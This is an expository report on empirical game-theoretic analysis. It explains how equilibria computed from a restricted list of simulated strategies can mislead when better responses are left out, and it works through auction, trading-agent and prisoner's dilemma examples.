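# Omitted strategies in simulation-based games: how an equilibrium can mislead when better responses were left out

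## How games are built from simulations, and what gets left out

Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses simulations to study auctions, markets and other strategic situations that are too complicated to solve by hand. The analyst writes a computer simulation of the situation, chooses a short list of strategies for the participants, runs the simulation for combinations of those strategies, and records each participant's average payoff. The analyst then uses game theory to look for an equilibrium, a combination that no participant would want to depart from. Researchers have applied the method to auctions, financial markets, poker and network security. Its main weakness is that the analysis covers only the listed strategies, so a participant in an apparent equilibrium can sometimes do better with a strategy the analyst didn't think of. This report calls the resulting error "omitted-strategy bias",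 a descriptive name for a problem that has several names in the literature.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a seller will earn from a sealed-bid auction. Three bidders compete for one painting. Each privately knows what it is worth to them, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100. The highest bid wins, and the winner pays that bid. The analyst programs three bidding rules: offer 20, 30 or 40 percent of your value. In the simulations, when everyone offers 40 percent, each bidder makes 15 on average. If only one bidder switches, they make 9.8 by offering 30 percent and 5 by offering 20 percent. So the analyst reports that bidders will offer 40 percent and that the seller will collect about 30. But the analyst never simulated offering 50 percent, which earns a bidder 17 on average against two rivals who offer 40 percent.

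This auction happens to have an exact solution, which is how one can tell what the analyst missed. Reeves (2005), in *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, used it as a test case for simulation methods and worked out the payoffs. If one bidder offers a fraction $k'$ of their value while two rivals offer a fraction $k$ that is no larger, the bidder's average payoff is

$$\frac{100\,(1-k')\left(2-(k/k')^2\right)}{4},$$

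which comes to 15 for $k'=k=0.4$ and to 17 for $k'=0.5$. The symmetric equilibrium of the real auction is to offer two-thirds of one's value, and the seller then collects 50, not 30. A careful analyst would have become suspicious, because 40 percent was the highest rule on the list, and would have tried something higher. That remedy works in a game with one good, one round and one number to choose. With ten rounds and a stream of prices to react to, it is much less clear where to look.

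### The terms

A *player* is a participant whose choices affect the outcome, and a *payoff* is what the player gets from it, usually averaged over whatever is random. A *strategy* is a rule that assigns an action to every combination of the player's private information and what the game has revealed so far. For example, "offer 40 percent of your value" is a strategy, and the action it assigns to a player with a value of 60 is a bid of 24. A *mixed strategy* chooses among strategies at random with fixed probabilities. A *strategy profile*, or profile, lists one strategy, mixed or not, for each player. A profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs.

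Most profiles are not equilibria, and it is useful to know by how much they miss. The measure is *regret*. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, define player $i$'s regret at a profile $\sigma$ as

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma)=\max_{t\in S_i}\,u_i(t,\sigma_{-i})\;-\;u_i(\sigma).$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of strategies open to player $i$, $t$ is any one of them, $u_i$ is the player's payoff, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other players' strategies. The first term is what the player would earn from a *best response*, the strategy that does best when the others' strategies are fixed, and the second is what the player earns now. The regret of a profile is the largest regret of any player, and it is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

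That formula depends on which strategies are in $S_i$, so three games need separate names. The *base game*, written $\Gamma$ and also called the "full game", contains every strategy that the simulator or the rules allow. The *restricted game*, $\Gamma_{\downarrow X}$, is the base game with each player limited to a chosen list $X$ of *candidate strategies*. The *empirical game*, $\hat\Gamma_{\downarrow X}$, is a model of the restricted game whose payoffs are averages from simulation runs. The hat indicates that those averages contain error. An analyst computes an equilibrium of the empirical game, hopes it is close to an equilibrium of the restricted game, and usually wants to draw conclusions about the base game.

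In the painting auction, the profile in which everyone offers 40 percent has a regret of zero in the restricted game. If a bidder can switch to any rule of the form "offer a fixed fraction of your value", the regret is about 2, since offering half is very nearly the best such rule. In the base game, where bidding rules are unrestricted, the regret is 4. Reeves gives the best response there, which is to offer two-thirds of one's value but never more than the highest bid the rivals could make, here 40. That rule earns 19. The same profile in the same auction therefore has a regret of 0, 2 or 4 depending on which deviations are allowed, so a regret figure is nearly meaningless unless the set of deviations is given with it.

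Using a long list of strategies is impractical because the table grows too fast. With $n$ players and $|S|$ strategies each, there are $|S|^n$ profiles. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of players on each strategy matters, which cuts the count to $\binom{n+|S|-1}{n}$, but that still grows quickly. Reeves tested brute force on a four-bidder version of the sealed-bid auction with 41 different fractions. That meant 135,751 profiles at 15,000 simulations each, or about two billion simulated auctions, for a game whose answer was already known. Those auctions are quick to simulate, but Wellman and colleagues report that a single run of one supply-chain trading game took seven hours of processor time.

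### A sequential auction with three bidding rules

The survey's running example is more complex than the painting example. Three bidders compete in three sealed-bid auctions, held one after another. Each auction sells one good, and the winner pays their own bid. What a good is worth to a bidder depends on what the bidder has already won. The candidate strategies all start from the *myopic marginal value*, which is how much the good now on sale would add to the value of the bidder's current winnings, assuming the bidder wins nothing afterwards. If a bidder values one good at 60 and two together at 90, and has already won one, the marginal value of the next is 30. Under each strategy, the bidder offers a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the marginal value, so with $\rho=0.5$ this bidder offers 15.

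Wellman and colleagues allowed three fractions, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Three players with three strategies each make 27 profiles, but only ten are distinct because the game is symmetric. They simulated each distinct profile 10,000 times. The table below rearranges their estimates to show what one bidder earns from each fraction, given what the other two do.

| The other two bid | Payoff from 0.3 | Payoff from 0.5 | Payoff from 0.7 |
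|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

The top row shows that (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) is an equilibrium. A bidder there earns 51.5, but would earn only 44.2 by switching to 0.5 or 28.9 by switching to 0.7.

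It is also the only equilibrium of this empirical game. Bidding 0.7 earns less than bidding 0.3 in every row, so a rational bidder never bids 0.7. That removes the three rows in which a rival bids 0.7, including the two where 0.5 was the best choice. In the remaining rows, 0.3 always beats 0.5, though only by 36.9 to 36.8 in the fourth row. These payoffs are averages of noisy simulations, so a new batch of runs could reverse that order, which would make (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) a second equilibrium. The equilibrium at 0.3 holds by more than seven points, so it doesn't face the same risk from noise.

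Other strategies may well upset the equilibrium at $\rho=0.3$. The survey tries one, $\rho=0.4$, to illustrate a method for predicting payoffs without simulating them. Interpolating between the neighbouring entries predicts that a bidder who moves from 0.3 to 0.4 will earn 47.85, but simulation gives 50.48. This is below the equilibrium payoff of 51.5, but much closer to it than the table suggested. A parabola through the three known points (51.5 at 0.3, 50.48 at 0.4, 44.2 at 0.5) peaks near 0.33, about a quarter of a point above the equilibrium payoff. A curve through three points is no evidence that 0.33 is better, but the table does not rule out a better response between 0.3 and 0.5.

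The list has no entries below 0.3, so the equilibrium is at its edge, as with the painting. The list also leaves out other kinds of strategy. In the base game, a bid may depend on everything the bidder has seen in earlier rounds, but the three candidates use only the bidder's own winnings. None of them responds to the prices of earlier goods, although a low price in the first auction might be a sign of weak competition in the second. None varies its fraction from round to round or holds back on the first good because two more are coming. Wellman and colleagues call holding back the most natural improvement. They present the myopic rules as a baseline and are open about their limits. But a reader who saw only the sentence "the equilibrium is to bid 30 percent of marginal value" would not know which of these alternatives the analyst had compared it with.

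### Noise, bad simulators and missing strategies

An equilibrium from a simulated game can be wrong about the world for three separate reasons, and they call for different remedies.

*Payoff noise* is the gap between a simulated average and the true expected payoff. It typically produces spurious equilibria, which are profiles that look stable only because of chance variation in the runs. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random sequential auctions with 27 profiles each and searched them for approximate equilibria. With 100 runs per profile they found many spurious ones, and the number fell steadily as they increased the runs to 1,000. If every estimated payoff lies within $\epsilon$ of its true value, then an equilibrium of the empirical game has a regret of at most $2\epsilon$ in the restricted game, because the deviation may be worth up to $\epsilon$ more than estimated and the current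 strategy up to $\epsilon$ less. Standard statistical bounds give the number of runs needed to achieve a chosen $\epsilon$ with high probability. That number grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

A *simulator that misdescribes the world* causes a different problem. For example, real bidders may value the goods differently from the simulated ones, or telephone each other before the sale. More runs then give a more precise estimate of the payoffs in the wrong game. Fixing this requires better knowledge of the actual market, which no calculation inside the model can replace.

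*Omitted strategies* are the third reason. Even with a perfect simulator and exact payoffs, a profile can be an equilibrium only because a better response was left off the list. With infinitely many runs, the painting analyst's figures would settle at exactly 15, 9.84 and 5, but "offer half" would still be missing. Statistical bounds don't help, because they cover only the payoffs of the strategies on the list. Likewise, a confidence interval around a regret estimate, however narrow, covers only offers of 20, 30 and 40 percent.

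It can be hard to tell an omitted strategy from a fault in the simulator, but an analyst can check whether the existing simulator could have run the strategy. It could have run "offer half", so that strategy was omitted. It gave players no way to communicate before the sale, so the lack of collusion is a fault in the simulator. The distinction matters because an analyst can look for omitted strategies without changing the simulator, by running new rules against the supposed equilibrium and checking whether any earns more.

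Reeves listed reasons why an equilibrium found in a simulation-based game may fail in the underlying game. Restricted strategy sets came first, then sampling error, then further approximations such as simulating fewer players than the real game has. Nearly two decades later, sampling error was still better understood than the effect of omitted strategies. Wellman and colleagues devote a long chapter to the statistics of payoff estimates, but they concede that "we typically lack strong theoretical connections" between the restricted game and the base game, except in the limit, and that confidence generally rests on experiments.

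### Where the method came from

Empirical games have been built from restricted sets of strategies from the start. As far as Wellman and colleagues know, Armantier, Florens and Richard (2000), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models*, were the first to describe an empirical game in terms of a constrained set of strategies. They were studying auctions whose equilibrium nobody could write down. In the published version, *Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (2008), they define a *constrained strategic equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player must choose from a limited subset of strategies, and they prove that under standard conditions such equilibria lead to a true one as the subsets expand. They treat the constraint as an approximation that the analyst improves step by step, and they offer ways to check how good it is, including a comparison of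 the constrained equilibrium with its unconstrained best response.

The simulated payoff table originated separately in computer science. William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation studied how supply chains form when firms bid for their places in them. Walsh simulated combinations of bidding strategies from one family, estimated the payoffs, and computed approximate equilibria among the strategies tested. In 2002 Walsh and colleagues at IBM argued for the approach in general and named the table the *heuristic payoff table*. Their pricing and bidding games had up to twenty agents and three strategies. Twenty interchangeable agents with three strategies make 231 profiles, which probably explains why they stopped at three strategies.

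Researchers at the University of Michigan, where Reeves wrote the dissertation, then developed the method over two decades. Their simulations became much richer, which made the lists of candidate strategies harder to trust. Patrick Jordan and Michael Wellman warned in 2009 that the chance of omitting a useful strategy grows with the complexity of the simulation. A strategy is a rule for every situation a player might face, so each price, round or message added to make the simulation more realistic gives players' rules more to depend on and enlarges the base game. Each run usually becomes slower as well, so the analyst can test fewer candidates.

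## Why an equilibrium of a short list can fail in the full game

A player who abandons a supposed equilibrium can switch to another strategy on the analyst's list or to one that the analyst left off. Full-game regret counts both, and it helps to separate them. Let $\sigma$ be a profile in which everyone plays candidate strategies. Then player $i$'s regret in the base game is

$$\epsilon_i^{\Gamma}(\sigma)=\Big[\max_{x\in X_i}u_i(x,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\Big]+\Big[\max_{t\in S_i}u_i(t,\sigma_{-i})-\max_{x\in X_i}u_i(x,\sigma_{-i})\Big].$$

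The first bracket is the gain from switching to the best candidate, which is the player's regret in the restricted game. The second is the additional gain available from strategies outside the list. Neither bracket can be negative.

If everyone in the painting auction offers 30 percent of their value, each bidder makes 17.5 on average. A bidder who switched to 40 percent would make 21.6, a gain of 4.1 that the analyst can read off the payoff table. The best response in the base game earns 25.1, so full-game regret is 7.6, of which 3.5 does not appear in the table. When everyone offers 40 percent, the entire regret of 4 comes from omitted rules.

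At every exact equilibrium of a restricted game, the first bracket, which measures regret within that game, is likewise zero by definition, so any regret in the full game must come from omitted strategies. If the equilibrium is only approximate, the first bracket is small instead of zero, and the second can still be any size. Wellman and colleagues note that the regret of a fixed profile never falls as the set of deviations grows. Restricted-game regret is therefore a lower bound on full-game regret, and at an exact equilibrium that bound is zero.

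### A longer list can be worse

Full-game regret can grow as the analyst adds strategies. *Strategy Exploration in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman, 2010) gives a small example in which two players each choose one of four strategies. The game is symmetric, so one player's payoffs are enough to describe it.

| Own strategy | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
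|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst starts with strategy 1 alone. The only possible equilibrium is (1, 1), where each player gets 1. A player who could switch to strategy 4 would get 4, so full-game regret is 3. The analyst then adds strategy 2, which does better than strategy 1 whatever the other player does. The equilibrium moves to (2, 2), where each player gets 2, but a player who switched to strategy 4 would get 6, so regret rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 moves the equilibrium to (3, 3), where switching to strategy 4 would raise a player's payoff from 3 to 8, a regret of 5. Regret falls to zero only when the analyst adds strategy 4 and the equilibrium moves to (4, 4).

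Every step looks like progress to the analyst, because the new strategy replaces the old one, the equilibrium payoff climbs from 1 to 2 to 3, and restricted-game regret stays at zero. Yet the omitted strategy, strategy 4, is the best choice against every opponent in the game. The process goes wrong because each addition changes what the other player does, and strategy 4 profits more from opponents who play 2 or 3 than from opponents who play 1. The order of the additions also matters. An analyst who had looked for the best response to (1, 1), as the double-oracle method does, would have added strategy 4 immediately.

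### The best profile a list contains

In that game, the list {1, 2, 3} does contain a profile with a regret of only 3, namely (1, 1). It just isn't the equilibrium of the list. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman proposed judging a list by the most stable profile it can express, which they called the *minimum-regret constrained profile*:

$$\mathrm{MRCP}(\Gamma,X)=\arg\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(X)}\epsilon^{\Gamma}(\sigma).$$

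Here $\Delta(X)$ is the set of profiles in which each player plays a candidate strategy or a mixture of them. Regret is measured against all strategies in the base game, including those left off the list.

The regret of this profile never rises as the list grows. Any mixture over the old list is also a mixture over the new one, with zero probability on the additions, and its full-game regret stays the same because the base game hasn't changed. The new minimum is therefore taken over a set that includes all the old profiles. In the 4 by 4 game, the minimum is 3 for the first three lists and 0 for the last, while the regrets of the restricted equilibria are 3, 4, 5 and 0. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022) point out in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that the minimum reaches zero exactly when the list contains every strategy used in some equilibrium of the base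 game.

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the restricted equilibrium does worse than some crude alternatives. It is a two-player zero-sum game with strategies A, B and C. C beats A by 3, B beats C by 2, B beats A by 0.1, and a strategy against itself scores 0. The list contains A and C but not B. C is better than A against either of them, so both players choose C in the restricted equilibrium. The next table applies the two brackets to this profile, to two mixtures that they compare it with, and to the minimum-regret profile. In each row both players use the same mixture.

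| Profile | Gain from the best listed strategy | Further gain from B | Full-game regret per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| C always (restricted equilibrium) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A half the time, C half | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A one-third, C two-thirds | 1 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| A 41 percent, C 59 percent (minimum regret) | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |

The equilibrium has the largest regret of the four profiles. It puts all its weight on C, and B does very well against C. Mixing in some A makes the profile less stable within the list, because a player would now gain by always choosing C, but that gain is smaller than the reduction in B's advantage. Regret is lowest when switching to B and switching to C would gain a player exactly the same amount.

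The same problem appears in other games. Wang and colleagues sampled 30 lists of between 3 and 13 strategies from a synthetic game with 200, and compared each list's equilibrium with its minimum-regret profile. The equilibrium's full-game regret was on average about twice as large, and the two were equal only once. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) ran a similar comparison on Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck. For one of their lists of seven strategies, the equilibrium had a regret of 0.78, while the best profile they found had a regret of 0.31.

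The minimum-regret profile is useful for judging the list, but this does not mean analysts should report it instead of the list's equilibrium. It forecasts play poorly, because players who had only A and C to choose from would not stay at 41 and 59 percent. It is also hard to compute, because each candidate mixture needs its own best response from the full game, and the search over mixtures can get stuck at a local minimum. An analyst who can compute those best responses has already solved much of the problem of omitted strategies. When Wang and colleagues used the profile to choose which strategy to add next, alternatives sometimes did better.

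### False equilibria and missing ones

The error described so far is a *false equilibrium*, a profile that is stable on the short list but unstable in the base game. A short list can also produce a *missing equilibrium*, an equilibrium of the base game that uses a strategy the analyst never listed. The painting auction has a false equilibrium in which everyone offers 40 percent and a missing one in which everyone offers two-thirds, but either error can occur without the other.

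For example, two friends are choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach, the first friend gets 3 and the second gets 2. These payoffs are swapped if both go to Stravinsky, and both friends get nothing if they split up. An analyst who lists only "go to Bach" finds the equilibrium in which both go to Bach. This is also an equilibrium of the full game, with zero regret, so a search for profitable deviations will find none. But the analyst has missed the equilibrium in which both go to Stravinsky, and would report that the first friend does better in the game, even though the second does better in the missed equilibrium.

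Wellman and colleagues describe the corresponding errors from payoff noise with two terms from information retrieval. *Precision* is the share of reported equilibria that are real, and *recall* is the share of real equilibria that are reported. Noise can lower both. With exact payoffs, omission lowers recall only when a real equilibrium uses a strategy that is not on the list. If all its strategies are listed, it is also an equilibrium of the restricted game, because players there have fewer deviations to choose from. Omission can lower precision even when the list includes every strategy used in a real equilibrium. The strategy that would upset a false equilibrium may play no part in any real one, and so may have looked safe to drop.

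Testing a reported profile against new strategies can expose a false equilibrium, but it does not show how many other equilibria of the full game are missing. Either error can seriously distort an analyst's prediction of a seller's revenue. Even a false equilibrium with very small regret can do so if revenue at the true equilibrium is very different.

### Bounding what an omitted strategy could add

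Omission is harmless if every omitted strategy has a good enough stand-in on the list. Suppose that for each omitted strategy $t$ of player $i$ there is a candidate $x$ such that

$$u_i(t,s_{-i})\le u_i(x,s_{-i})+d$$

for every combination $s_{-i}$ of listed strategies that the other players might use. If the others mix, both sides of the inequality are averaged with the same weights, so it still holds. And at a restricted equilibrium $\sigma$, no candidate earns more than $u_i(\sigma)$. Putting these together gives

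$$u_i(t,\sigma_{-i})\le u_i(x,\sigma_{-i})+d\le u_i(\sigma)+d,$$

so if this is true for every player, full-game regret is at most $d$. If the equilibrium is approximate, its restricted-game regret is added to $d$.

The stand-in has to be the same candidate against all the listed opponents. For example, suppose an omitted strategy earns 1 against either of two opponents, while one candidate earns 1 against the first and 0 against the second, and another candidate does the reverse. Some candidate matches the omitted strategy against each opponent alone, but if an opponent mixes the two equally, the omitted strategy still earns 1 and each candidate earns only a half.

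A stand-in may be a mixture of candidates, which sometimes gives a smaller $d$. *Algorithms for Finding Approximate Formations in Games* (Jordan and Wellman, 2010) defines the regret of a whole list as the most that any player could gain by being allowed off it, over all the ways the others might mix their listed strategies. By the minimax theorem, this regret equals the smallest $d$ that mixed stand-ins can achieve. It can be computed with one linear program for each omitted strategy if the payoffs of the omitted strategies are known.

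Jordan and Wellman observe that this measure, too, can rise when the list grows. In the 4 by 4 game, strategy 4 is at most 3 better than its stand-in when only strategy 1 is on the list. This maximum rises to 4 with strategies 1 and 2 on the list, and to 5 with strategies 1, 2 and 3. These values equal the regrets of the restricted equilibria. Adding a strategy gives each player a better stand-in, which pushes $d$ down, but it also gives them a new opposing strategy to exploit, which can push $d$ up by more.

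In games whose payoffs change smoothly, an analyst can use a grid to bound $d$. If changing a strategy's one parameter by a unit never changes its payoff by more than $L$, and the candidates are spaced $h$ apart, then each omitted setting is within $h/2$ of a candidate and $d$ is at most $Lh/2$. This argument often fails for auctions. If a rival bids exactly 20 and the good is worth 60 to you, raising your bid from 19.99 to 20.01 raises your payoff from 0 to 39.99. Even a tiny increase past 20 causes this jump, so no finite $L$ works. Armantier and colleagues group auctions with patent races and price competition between firms as games in which the highest score takes everything.

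Uncertainty about rivals' bids can remove the jump. In the painting auction, if rivals bid 40 percent of values you don't know, their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 40, so adding a cent to your bid raises your expected payoff by at most about two cents. But if one of the listed rules is to bid a round number, or to bid the seller's minimum price regardless of value, many bids land on the same point and the jump returns.

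In a single first-price auction, rounding bids up avoids this problem. If a candidate always bids the next multiple of $h$ above an omitted rule's bid, it wins whenever the omitted rule wins and pays at most $h$ more. As long as the omitted rule never bids above value, the candidate loses at most $h$ by winning extra auctions. So $d$ is at most $h$ even with jumps. But the list would need the rounded-up version of every rule it leaves out, and even with only ten possible values and ten bid levels there are ten billion bidding rules. In a sequence of auctions, rounding up may not work at all, because winning one more good in the first round can change what everyone does in the second.

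### Lists that contain their own best responses

An analyst doesn't need a stand-in for every omitted strategy if the best responses are already on the list. A list is *closed under best response* if, whenever the players mix over listed strategies in any proportions, each player's best responses are also listed. The second bracket of the decomposition is then zero at every profile of listed strategies, so full-game regret equals restricted-game regret. Jordan and Wellman prove this equality and note that every closed list contains at least one equilibrium of the base game. An omitted strategy may still be profitable against some profile of strategies from a closed list, but a listed one will be at least as profitable.

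The literature has two versions of the idea. A *CURB set* ("closed under rational behavior") contains the best responses to opponents who randomise independently. A *formation* also contains the best responses to opponents whose random choices are correlated. With two players, each has only one opponent, so the definitions coincide. With more players, a formation may have to be larger, but it is easier to compute because checking whether a strategy is ever a best response becomes a linear problem.

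The length of a list is a poor guide to whether its equilibrium can be trusted, because a closed list can be very short. In the 4 by 4 game, strategy 4 alone is closed because it is the best response to itself, while the longer list {1, 2, 3} is not closed. In the painting auction, the single rule "offer two-thirds of your value" is closed. But both games have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and an analyst who already knew that equilibrium would have little need for the theory.

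When a game has no equilibrium without randomising, closed lists tend to be long. Jordan and Wellman generated 100 games of each of two types, with two players and ten strategies per player. In one type, all payoffs were drawn independently, and about 58 percent of the games had an equilibrium without randomising. In the other, what was good for one player tended to be bad for the other, and only 14 percent did. They concluded, partly from earlier experiments by Michael Benisch and colleagues, that in the remaining games an exactly closed list is unlikely to be much smaller than the whole game. They then looked for approximately closed lists. With about 9 percent of the profiles, equivalent to three of each player's ten strategies, the lists they found typically had about three-quarters of the regret of the best single profile without randomising, which is an improvement but still far from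 zero.

Checking that a list is closed is also circular, because the analyst needs to know what the strategies outside it would earn. Jordan and Wellman partly address this for profiles that nobody has simulated by assuming the highest possible payoff for the strategy being tested and the lowest possible for its competitors. This never wrongly excludes a strategy. But if the analyst knows nothing about how an omitted strategy performs, the method assigns it the highest payoff everywhere and so cannot exclude it.

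### Letting the list grow without end

The remaining approach is to keep enlarging the list and hope that its equilibria settle down to a real one. This is what Armantier and colleagues proved for their constrained strategic equilibria. Their theorem concerns lists $S^1\subseteq S^2\subseteq\cdots$, each of which may contain infinitely many strategies, and has four conditions:

- Taken together, the lists come arbitrarily close to every strategy profile in the base game.
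- Each player's expected payoff, averaged over everyone's private information, is a continuous function of the strategies.
- Every list has an equilibrium.
- The space of strategy profiles is *compact*, meaning that any infinite sequence of profiles in it has a subsequence that converges to a profile in it.

Then the base game has an equilibrium, and any sequence of restricted equilibria has a subsequence that converges to one.

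Suppose the restricted equilibria $s^k$ converge to a profile $s$, and let $t$ be any deviation by player $i$. Because the lists come arbitrarily close to every strategy as $k$ grows, there are listed strategies $t^k$ that converge to $t$. Since $s^k$ is an equilibrium of the restricted game and $t^k$ is on the list, $u_i(t^k,s^k_{-i})\le u_i(s^k)$. By continuity, the inequality holds in the limit, which gives $u_i(t,s_{-i})\le u_i(s)$. No player can gain by deviating from $s$, so $s$ is an equilibrium of the full game.

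Compactness guarantees that every sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges. It fails, for example, if the strategies include every trading rule of the form "raise your bid if the $k$-th decimal digit of the last price is even", for $k=1,2,3,\ldots$, with prices that can take any value in a range. Any two of these rules disagree at about half of all prices, so no subsequence converges. Armantier and colleagues exclude such rules by limiting how much a bid can go up and down in total as the bidder's value changes. This limit does little harm in the auctions they study, because Philip Reny had already proved that those auctions have an equilibrium in which bids never fall as values rise. The approximation is also good in practice. For a single good with four bidders, they restricted bids to a rule made of two straight lines, and a bidder who could use any rule gained only 0.10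 percent in expected profit by departing from the restricted equilibrium.

Simulation studies of markets are seldom in this position. A trading strategy may respond to a long history of prices, and usually nobody has proved that a well-behaved equilibrium exists. The analyst can make the strategy set compact by allowing only smooth or simple rules, but the excluded rules are then omitted strategies, which the theorem does not cover.

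The requirement that the lists come close to every strategy in the full game is just as demanding. In the sequential auction from Wellman and colleagues, an analyst could keep adding finer fractions of the myopic marginal value, such as 0.31 and 0.32, forever. At best, the equilibria would converge to an equilibrium among bidders who use such fractions. None of the additions would bring the list closer to a rule that responds to the first-round price.

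The theorem also doesn't give a rate of convergence or guarantee that each step improves on the last. The 4 by 4 game satisfies compactness and continuity automatically, as does any game with finitely many strategies and exact payoffs. Yet its restricted equilibria get worse at every step before the last, when they reach the true equilibrium. Every analyst has to stop at some finite list, and so needs evidence about that particular list.

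## How analysts choose candidate strategies, and the biases that follow

Analysts think up some candidate strategies, copy others from published work, and generate more by varying a parameter or training a program, rather than drawing them at random from the base game. Each source tends to miss particular kinds of strategy, so an analyst who knows where a list came from can often guess what it lacks.

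### Where the candidates come from

Most lists begin with rules of thumb based on the analyst's knowledge of the field, such as bidding a fraction of marginal value in the sequential auction. These lists leave out whatever the analyst didn't think of, and usually also rules that look foolish. Giveaway, a strategy for simulated financial markets, looks foolish but can earn a profit. Each trader in these markets has a private *limit price*, the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may accept, and earns the difference between that limit and the price of the trade. Giveaway always quotes its own limit price, which seems to guarantee a profit of zero, but a buyer with a limit of 120 who offers that amount when a seller is already asking 100 pays only 100 and earns 20.

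Giveaway is a trading algorithm that came with a free simulator of markets, as a stub for users to edit. *Methods Matter* (Cliff and Rollins, 2020) tested it against GDX, which IBM researchers had presented in 2002 as possibly the best published algorithm. In a traditional simulator with a fixed equilibrium price, GDX traders made the higher average profit in 12,335 of 19,000 sessions. When prices moved and the traders ran in parallel, as in real markets, Giveaway traders did so in 13,538 of 19,000 sessions.

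Published benchmarks let an analyst compare new results with old ones, but they include only strategies that someone was willing to publish. A firm with a profitable trading algorithm has good reason to keep it secret. Cliff (2019), in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, concedes that strategies better than the published ones may be in use in real markets, where outsiders cannot test them.

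Tournament entries come from many teams trying to win, so they are often stronger and more varied than one analyst's ideas. Kiekintveld (2008), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, used them to study a supply-chain game in which six manufacturers buy components and sell computers over 220 simulated days. To save simulation time, Kiekintveld treated the six as three players with two manufacturers each. The 2005 entries had an equilibrium that mixed four agents. A player who switched from it to one of three top 2006 agents gained between 4.2 and 5.3 million dollars under the 2005 rules, which is very large given that the 2005 winner had averaged 4.7 million in the finals. None of the 2005 entries that Kiekintveld tested gave a player a reason to switch from the equilibrium of the 2006 entries, but this is weak evidence that the equilibrium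 would hold against later entries, which didn't exist yet.

Tournaments also give entrants little reason to write strategies that work well when everybody adopts them, so such strategies might never be entered. Teams prepare their programs to play against other teams' programs, and seldom against copies of their own. Kiekintveld found that all the agents tended to do poorly against copies of themselves.

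A grid varies a parameter within a fixed form of strategy, so it leaves out every other form. It may also stop short of the best setting, as the painting analyst's did at 40 percent. A grid that suits one version of a game can be badly placed for another. In the sequential auction with three bidders, the equilibrium was at 0.3, the lowest fraction on the list. Wellman and colleagues simulated the same three fractions with five bidders. If all five bid 0.3, each earns 37.6, but one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2. Adding bidders therefore changes where the grid should be finer.

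A neural network of a fixed design has thousands or millions of parameters instead of one. It can represent far more rules than a hand-made grid, but it cannot respond to information that isn't among its inputs. The analyst also sees only the parameter settings that training finds, and these depend on the training opponents. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against a collection of more than 170 opponents, and all the trained strategies won standard tournaments against that same collection. This is good evidence that the training worked, but the tournaments didn't test how the winners would do against an opponent from outside the collection.

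### What the list restricts

Adding a hundred candidates with the same limitation does not remove it, so it helps to check what all the strategies on a list have in common.

The candidate strategies may all ignore the same information. In an electronic market, the *order book* shows the current offers to buy and sell and the quantity at each price. The best-known academic trading algorithms learn from quotes and past trades but ignore the quantities and any imbalance between buyers and sellers. Hanifan and Cartlidge (2020), in *Fools Rush In*, point out that high-frequency traders in real markets routinely use this information.

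Candidate strategies may also share the same limited set of actions. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, observe that almost all the published trading algorithms choose only a price. Real traders also decide how much to trade and when, and may accept a worse price to finish sooner.

The effect of limiting memory is easiest to quantify in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy that looks back $n$ rounds and never randomises assigns a move to each of $4^n$ histories. Leaving aside the opening moves, there are $2^{4^n}$ such strategies, which is 16 for one round, 65,536 for two and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ for three. Much of the research concentrated on strategies that look back one round. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework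 for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) reports a learned two-round strategy that outperforms a wide range of others. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search for rare three-round strategies that sustain cooperation without letting an opponent get ahead.

Extra memory doesn't help against a single known opponent who looks back only one round, because that opponent's next move depends only on the last outcome. One of the 16 simplest strategies is then a best response. But if the opponent's strategy was drawn from a mixture, a player with a longer memory can work out which strategy it is facing.

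Timing is easy to overlook. In the first version of the supply-chain game, early orders for components raised the price of later ones. Entrants gradually bought earlier, until they were buying most of their components on the first day, when they knew almost nothing about customer demand. An analyst whose candidates all spread their orders over the game would have missed this strategy, although the simulator could have run it.

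The usual trading simulators let every trader act once per time step however long its calculation takes, so no strategy can gain by reacting quickly. By the test given earlier, this is a fault in the simulator. Hanifan and Cartlidge corrected it by measuring how long each algorithm took and letting the faster ones act more often. They compared Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), then widely regarded as the best published algorithm, with Shaver, which improves the best current price by a penny whenever its limit allows. AA earned more when both acted equally often. But AA took 9.5 microseconds to respond and Shaver took 6.9, and when Shaver was allowed to act about 1.4 times as often, it earned significantly more than AA.

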